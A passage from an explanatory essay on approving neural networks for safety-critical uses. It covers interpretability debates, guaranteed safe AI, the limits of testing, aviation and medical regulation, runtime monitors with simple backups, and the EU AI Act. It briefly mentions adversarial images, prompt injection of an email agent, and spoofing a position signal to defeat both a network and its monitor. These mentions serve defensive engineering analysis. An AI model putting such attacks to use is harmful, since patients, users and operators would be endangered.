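Even without an attacker, the network can do more harm than the alternative while making fewer errors, because some errors are worse than others. Suppose a missed cancer does as much harm as 20 false alarms. If all 100 of the network's errors are missed cancers, they do as much harm as 2,000 false alarms. If the alternative's 500 errors are 50 missed cancers and 450 false alarms, they do as much harm as 1,450 false alarms.

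The last row of the table assumes that the two networks' ordinary errors are independent and that somebody correctly settles every disagreement between them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the general rule that if two components fail independently, each at most once in n cases, both fail together at most once in n² cases. Two networks that each err once in 10,000 cases would then err together once in 100 million. But networks trained on similar data may make similar mistakes, and a perturbation designed to fool one often fools others, so adding a second network may reduce failures by less than the rule predicts, or not at all if the two always fail together.

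A network installed in a thousand hospitals also makes the same mistake in all of them, whereas radiologists differ in the mistakes they make. An attacker who finds a method that works can use it in every hospital at once, so a year without attacks is weak evidence that the next year will be free of them.

### The case for avoiding opaque models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that courts and hospitals should replace black boxes with interpretable models. Black boxes here include models too complicated to understand and models their owners keep secret. An interpretable model has a restricted form that people can follow, such as a short list of if-then rules.

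Rudin's central claim is that using a transparent model instead of a black box usually sacrifices little or no accuracy when the data form a table with meaningful columns. American courts use a proprietary program called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also doesn't account for how serious the current crime is. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, but in a transparent model they could see it immediately and adjust for it.

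Interpretability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made much larger gains by interpreting the results and using them to find and correct faults in the data.

Rudin rejects keeping the black box and adding an explanation. An explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, and if one matches only 90% of the time, users can't tell when it is wrong. Even an explanation that matches well can mislead. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, and not use race itself.

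Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong, since a sufficient reason can be exactly right about one decision without replacing the whole model. The claim about accuracy is convincing for tabular data but less so for images, where Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought major gains. Rudin hopes to build some interpretability into those networks, but they could still have adversarial examples. Interpretable models aren't necessarily robust either, since a rule with a threshold at age 21 can give different answers for two people born a day apart. Rudin's advice therefore addresses the limits on explanation, mainly for tabular data, but not those on robustness.

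In a reply to Zhou and Sun in Communications of the ACM, the software engineer David Parnas sets a stricter standard, writing that developers of safety-critical products must "know exactly what their product will do in all possible circumstances". A neural network that surprises its developers fails this test, but Parnas admits that most complex software fails it too. The standard may demand more than safety requires. The engineers behind ACAS Xu don't need to know every score their networks will produce if they can prove that none of the resulting advice is dangerous. A similar proof for a network that reads mammograms would need a precise definition of a dangerous answer, and nobody can write one in terms of pixels.

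### The case for accepting them

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and psychiatrists have used lithium for half a century without knowing why it stabilises mood. Treatments based on plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because a theory of cancer implied that this would stop the disease from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Where tested results are more reliable than theories, patients may be better off with an accurate network than with a less accurate model that people can understand.

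Human judgement is opaque too. A radiologist can give reasons for a diagnosis, but those reasons may not be what produced it, and an equally qualified colleague may disagree. A hospital can at least run a network on thousands of old cases and count its errors.

This position also suggests a different reading of the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, but it would have been a mistake to use it to decide who needed that care. The remedy is to test a system on the exact decision it will make and allow it to make only that decision.

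*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments from both sides, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

The comparison with aspirin works for explanation but not for robustness, because attackers search for images on which a network fails, while nobody searches for patients whom aspirin will harm. A clinical trial can measure how often the network errs on ordinary patients, but not how many images someone will alter next year.

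Both sides could accept an interpretable model that was as accurate as a network. They disagree mostly about how often interpretable models are that accurate. Rudin's evidence comes largely from courts, power grids and finance, while the case for putting accuracy first is strongest for medical images.

### Systems that come with a proof

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using neural networks for learning but generally not in the finished product. A network would first learn a skill. AI tools would then translate what it had learned into ordinary code and write a proof that the code meets a specification. A small, trusted program would check the proof, and computer chips would be designed to run powerful AI only if it had such a proof. Checking is the easy part, since a proof checker for the formal language Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python.

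Neither Rice's theorem nor NP-hardness rules this out, because nobody has to verify an arbitrary program. AI has also become much better at finding proofs. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending a related approach, reports that language models' success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark for automated theorem proving, rose from 26% to 63% in one year. Translating networks into code is far less advanced. Researchers often find many candidate mechanisms even in tiny networks, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves call the inner workings of language models "far too messy" to verify easily.

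They also argue that proof is the only path to controllable AI. Gödel's completeness theorem states that any statement true in every mathematical world that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that a safety property with no proof can be violated, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may find out how. But the violation only has to exist in some world that fits the axioms, which may not be the actual one. If the axioms describe a finite machine completely, the violation is real, but then every true property has a proof. That proof may have to list every case and be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one is little evidence of danger.

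Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both Tegmark and Omohundro, later described a broader family of designs called guaranteed safe AI. A system of this kind may contain any neural network, provided that three other components check what it does:

- *World model*: a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- *Safety specification*: a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
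- *Verifier*: a program that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

They compare this with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Suppose a verifier proves a system safe over n steps, but the world model has up to an ε chance of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues put the probability that the system is actually safe at no less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000.

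The world model for two aircraft is mostly geometry and speeds. For a medical diagnosis system, Dalrymple and colleagues list "a model of the human body" and a model of environmental factors. No such model is accurate enough to support a proof about one patient's diagnosis.

Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to models and not to the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson's example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee against bugs in its software but none about the landing. Dickson also points out that people can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

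The post replies that a model can be vague and still be right. A model that only limits a temperature to less than 50 degrees can support a proof without predicting the exact temperature. In the post's virus example, a verifier could check whether any of the virus's proteins would let it enter a human cell, rather than simulate a whole human body, which Dickson thinks is necessary. This would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but a virus that passed could not infect anyone. Cryptography can establish the machine's identity by tying a proof to a particular device, if people trust its hardware.

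Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts the biology in such proposals, and in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* he compares what they require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The proposed check for viruses also covers less than the original goal. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted to screen genetic sequences for toxic products as well, which can do harm without any virus entering a cell.

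*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, because language is too open to specify safety formally. It suits power grids and supply chains better. A commenter asked how anyone could build a reliable model of human psychology, and what share of economically valuable work AI could still do if it were limited to verifiable tasks.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes further and argues that proving an advanced AI safe would be impossible even if someone had built a safe one. In support, it cites the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's remark that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. That possibility is a reason to state a proof's assumptions, but it applies equally to every calculation about a bridge and doesn't show that no useful proof exists.

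The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million. Its programme, as planned in 2024, was meant to show that AI can work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. The programme's director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that such agreement was less likely to be reached internationally in time. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has dropped a planned round of applications in physical systems and now concentrates on cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple had already named a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a demonstration.

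ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, so they are not evidence that proofs about physical systems failed. But the programme now focuses on software, where a world model can be close to exact, and the harder cases remain largely untested.

### Restricting the job

A developer can also keep the network and restrict its job. The table gives examples for the three systems.

| Restriction | Mammogram reader | Collision avoidance | Email agent |
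|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the inputs | Accept only images with a digital signature from the hospital's scanners | Give advice only within the ranges that a proof covers | Read only messages from known senders |
| Limit the authority | Move urgent images up the queue, but never dismiss one | Choose only among turns that a simple rule allows | Write drafts, but never send or pay |
| Require human review | A radiologist reads each image before seeing the network's answer | A remote pilot confirms the turn, if there is time | The user approves every payment |

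Restricting a network's inputs makes verification easier, because the verifier has fewer cases to check. It can also keep attackers out. In the break-even example, the network regains its advantage if signatures cut the share of altered images from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Restricting inputs doesn't make the network easier to understand, however, and someone has to decide which inputs to allow. That is easy for distances and speeds, but a program that recognises "normal" mammograms would be another classifier, which attackers might also fool.

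Limits on a network's authority restrict the harm it can do whatever it computes, so they work even if nobody can explain, verify or harden it. They are the best defence against prompt injection. Dalrymple and colleagues make the related point that engineers can specify safe behaviour for a whole car even though they can't specify correct object recognition. But such limits help little when the network's answer is itself dangerous, as when it wrongly reassures a patient. The system also needs a safe default. For a moving car, this means a backup controller, because nobody can simply switch the car off.

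Human review works well against pixel changes too small for people to see, because the reviewer still sees the tumour. It works less well against a fraudulent email, which may deceive the user as easily as the agent. Reviewers can also lose concentration. At the invented rate of 1 error in 10,000, the network in Boston would make about five errors a year without attacks, and a radiologist would have to stay alert through nearly 50,000 correct answers to catch them. Reading each image before seeing the network's answer helps prevent such lapses, but takes as long as working without the network.

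### The victims of abstaining

At the invented error rates, and with no attacks, a hospital with 50,000 mammograms a year would make 5 errors with the network and 25 without it, so not using the network would cause 20 more errors a year. If attackers altered 1 image in 1,000, the hospital would make about 50 errors with the network, 25 more than without it.

Patients can point to the network's answer when it misses their cancer, but they can't easily know that it would have found a cancer that a radiologist missed. A hospital that mainly fears lawsuits may therefore decide not to use the network even when it would prevent more harm than it caused.

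The harm of not deploying a network also depends on what people would use instead. In a town without a radiologist, the alternative may be no screening at all, so even a fragile network could save lives. People who go without an email agent mostly lose time, so even a small chance that the agent makes a ruinous payment can justify not using it.

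## How safety-critical fields decide without a full guarantee

A hospital or an airline usually can't make this choice alone, because a regulator has to approve the system first. Regulators ask for evidence that dangerous failures are rare enough, and much of that evidence comes from testing. They seldom demand proof that a network never fails.

### What testing can establish

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that such a result leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

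(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If p were any larger, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing a failure. A system that completes 1,000 trials without a failure therefore has a failure rate of at most about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. A single failure in the n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

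Regulators want any failure that could destroy a large aircraft to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, a developer would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. If the developer changes the software during that time, the count starts again.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined two ways around this and found that neither works. The first is to extrapolate from repairs. A program fails less often each time testers fix a fault, so a curve fitted to the improvements might predict when it will be reliable enough. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour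 flights after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

The other way is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority answer. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. The system then gives a wrong answer about once in 90 million hours if the failures are independent, but about once in 280 hours if all three versions always fail together. To find out which figure is closer, testers would have to measure how often two versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

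The calculation applies equally to neural networks and to the autopilots that airlines already use, because it treats the software as a closed box that receives inputs and gives right or wrong answers. Aviation regulators approve autopilots on other evidence. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, offers no guidance on predicting failure rates from development records. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's judgment that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Developers instead write down what each part of the program must do, trace the code back to those requirements, and run tests until they have exercised all the code.

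Neural networks weaken both of those substitutes. Three aircraft-industry engineers, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement, and that a single test can exercise every neuron, so complete coverage means very little. Network developers therefore face the same limit on testing as other software developers, but have less evidence to make up for the missing tests. Proofs like those for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks can fill part of that gap when the network has only a few inputs.

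Even a very long test covers only the conditions under which it was run. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that developers should aim for statistical guarantees, because failures are too easy to find for a perfect network to be a realistic goal. They measure failure as the share of inputs that the network gets wrong, weighted by how often each input occurs in use. An attacker changes those frequencies. A network that classifies a million ordinary scans correctly has an error rate of at most about three in a million on ordinary scans, but it may still have an adversarial example close to every one of them.

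### What aviation allows

Aviation authorities grade each piece of software or electronics by the worst effect its failure could have. The table gives the usual targets for large aircraft and applies the 3/n rule to a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
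| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 10,000 years |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 years |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 days |

In guidance published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said it would "initially" accept only applications without machine-learning parts at levels A and B. It set a similar restriction for air traffic control. EASA's reasons are that it has little experience with its own guidance, and that nobody has yet worked out how an applicant could show compliance with some of the hardest requirements at the top levels. Neither reason is an impossibility theorem, and EASA says it will reconsider as it gains experience. The ban is consistent with the table, since a fleet can gather enough evidence for level C in a year but not for level B in a working lifetime.

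At the lower levels, EASA wants a developer to show that the network is stable across its whole declared range of operation and robust in adverse conditions. It also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the network may do on new data, and explanations suited to the people who need them. The theorems about robustness and explanation don't rule out meeting these requirements, because the developer declares the range and proposes an acceptable level of robustness. Covering the whole range is still hard for a network that works from camera images, since nobody can describe every view of a runway in pixels.

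The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began with individual projects instead of general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, a small network that recommends a cruising altitude in place of a slower algorithm. The recommendation is a level D function because the pilot decides whether to follow it. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that the network meets the existing rules, and the FAA didn't relax any requirement even though the network was only one component of a larger system. The FAA also wants applicants to measure robustness directly, by testing how much a network's output changes when its input changes slightly.

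Both regulators have so far started with networks that stop learning before they enter service. Ladkin (2018) gives a reason in *AI and safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Airworthiness rules require a developer to show that a control system's risk is on the order of one in a billion, and nobody can show that for a network that keeps changing in flight.

EUROCAE and SAE, two aviation standards bodies, are drafting a common standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that might settle some of this. Its first edition will cover only levels C and D because the working group, which includes regulators, has not agreed on anything for levels A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first edition in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

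The European rules are changing too. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next guidance, which extends to reinforcement learning and to systems that work with no person present. According to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA accepts in the draft that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system and aims for "bounded and managed uncertainty". The draft would also let a system that makes flying safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless a failure would be catastrophic.

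For now, neural networks can be approved for advice and warnings but not for the most critical functions. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names runway-overrun alerts as a likely first approval in Europe, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

### Handing control to a simpler system

Engineers can also assume that the network will sometimes fail, and design the system to prevent the failure from doing harm. Where a developer can't fully explain or test a network, EASA recommends monitoring its output and switching to a conventional backup when something goes wrong. Engineers call the general method runtime assurance.

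Suppose a network flies a survey drone that must not cross a boundary, and the backup is a short program that only brakes.

1. Several times a second, the monitor reads the drone's position and speed from sensors that the network can't influence.
2. It assumes that the network will do the worst it can until the next opportunity to take over.
3. It calculates whether the drone could still stop before the boundary after that.
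4. If so, it passes the network's command to the motors. If not, the backup brakes at once.
5. The network gets control back only when the drone is well clear of the boundary, so that control doesn't flip back and forth.

The second step is easy to get wrong. At 20 metres per second, a drone that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. But suppose the backup can take 0.3 seconds to take over, and the network accelerates the drone towards the boundary at 5 metres per second squared during that time. The drone then covers 6.2 metres, reaches 21.5 metres per second and needs another 46.2 metres to stop. If its measured position may be wrong by 2 metres, the monitor has to act about 54.5 metres from the boundary, and a monitor set to 40 metres would let the drone cross it.

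At each check, the monitor either makes sure a safe stop will still be possible at the next check or triggers the stop immediately. A drone that starts far enough from the boundary therefore never crosses it, whatever the network computes.

This guarantee holds only if engineers can define "safe" in quantities that the monitor can measure. The backup must also work from every state in which it might take over. The monitor and the backup must both be simple enough to verify, and no single fault or attack may disable both the network and the monitor. If the drone's only position signal came from a satellite receiver, for instance, an attacker who faked that signal would defeat both. The system can meet these conditions and still be useless if the monitor intervenes too often.

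These conditions suit flight control better than perception. No simple program can check whether a picture contains a runway, because it would have to recognise runways itself. A simple program could compare the network's answer with the aircraft's position on a map, but that catches only errors large enough to contradict the map.

A good monitor greatly reduces the testing needed. If the network triggers a takeover at most once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail at most once in 100,000 takeovers, there is at most one accident in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 30,000 hours without a takeover and 300,000 successful takeovers, most of which could be simulated, instead of 3 billion hours of flight. The confidence drops from 95% to about 90%, because either limit could be wrong. The weak point of the calculation is that the simulated takeovers must resemble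 those the network would cause in flight.

EASA doesn't yet give full credit for such designs. Under its 2024 guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues read it, a network doesn't qualify for a lower assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system. EASA lets a monitor make up for gaps in testing and explanation, but not for a missing security assessment. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA wrote that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person needs training, alerts and a workable way to override the system.

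### What medicine accepts

Medical regulators tolerate far higher failure rates, because the patient is often already at risk and the alternative also fails. In the United States, a medical device needs a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, which means its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks. This standard is close to the break-even comparison between a network and its alternative, and no impossibility theorem conflicts with it.

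The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out what this means for AI in draft guidance in January 2025. It asks developers to describe the model and its data, report performance for different groups of patients, and plan how they will watch for a decline in performance after the device goes on sale. It lists inputs crafted to deceive the model among the security threats to consider. For transparency, it asks for the information people need to use the device properly, including its known limitations, but not for a faithful account of how the network reached each answer.

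IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, shows how the standard works. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, and it was the first device allowed to make a screening decision without a doctor interpreting the image. In the trial that supported its authorisation, it detected 173 of 198 patients with more than mild disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it. That miss rate would be far too high for flight control, but about half of Americans with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year, and for them the alternative was often no examination.

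The FDA also limited how the device may be used. Its only outputs are recommendations to refer the patient to a specialist or to repeat the test in a year, and it is not meant for patients who already have certain eye problems. The trial measured errors on ordinary photographs and included no attacks, so its results don't show how robust the device is. That gap may be acceptable for a clinic that takes its own photographs and has no reason to falsify them.

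### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and programs that screen job applicants. Three of its articles bear directly on the theorems:

- *Article 13* requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate and robust the system is, and which known circumstances could change that.
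- *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, resisting the habit of trusting it too much, and being able to override or stop it.
- *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and its security must include, "where appropriate", measures against adversarial examples.

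The Act originally applied these articles from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Aircraft fall under aviation law, but the Act obliges the EU to take the same requirements into account in that law. EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as the response to that obligation.

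Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić wrote in 2021, three years before the Act became law, that current methods might be illegal in some sectors because they produce unstable networks. The final wording doesn't support a claim that broad. The Act requires as much resilience as possible, which can't be more than a theorem allows, and the word "appropriate" leaves room for a network with some adversarial examples where nobody can exploit them. Their theorem guarantees a more stable alternative only for changes far too small to matter in a photograph, so it is poor evidence that a developer has failed to do something possible.

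A narrower version of the claim is plausible. An ordinary image classifier that fails under almost every attack could well breach Article 15 if attackers can reach it and its developer has taken no measures against them. The breach would be the lack of measures, which the developer could fix with adversarial training, restricted inputs or a monitor. Article 13 does not require an exact explanation of the network either. But a developer who supplied SHAP scores as the means of interpreting the output might mislead users about how the system would respond to a change in its input, which would defeat the article's purpose.

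The Act does forbid some uses. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The lawmakers' reasons include the imbalance of power between employer and employee, the limited reliability of such systems, and how poorly they generalise. As with EASA's ban, the technical reasons concern how systems perform today.

In its 2025 report on adversarial machine learning, NIST notes that full robustness may be impossible without further assumptions. It adds that for many tasks, machine learning has no equivalent of ciphers with mathematically proved security, so the design of defences remains ad hoc and fallible. It also warns that a system tuned for accuracy alone tends to be less robust, and that one tuned for robustness may be less accurate. NIST tells organisations that they may have to accept a trade-off and decide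 which property matters most for each use, but it doesn't conclude that they should stop using such systems.
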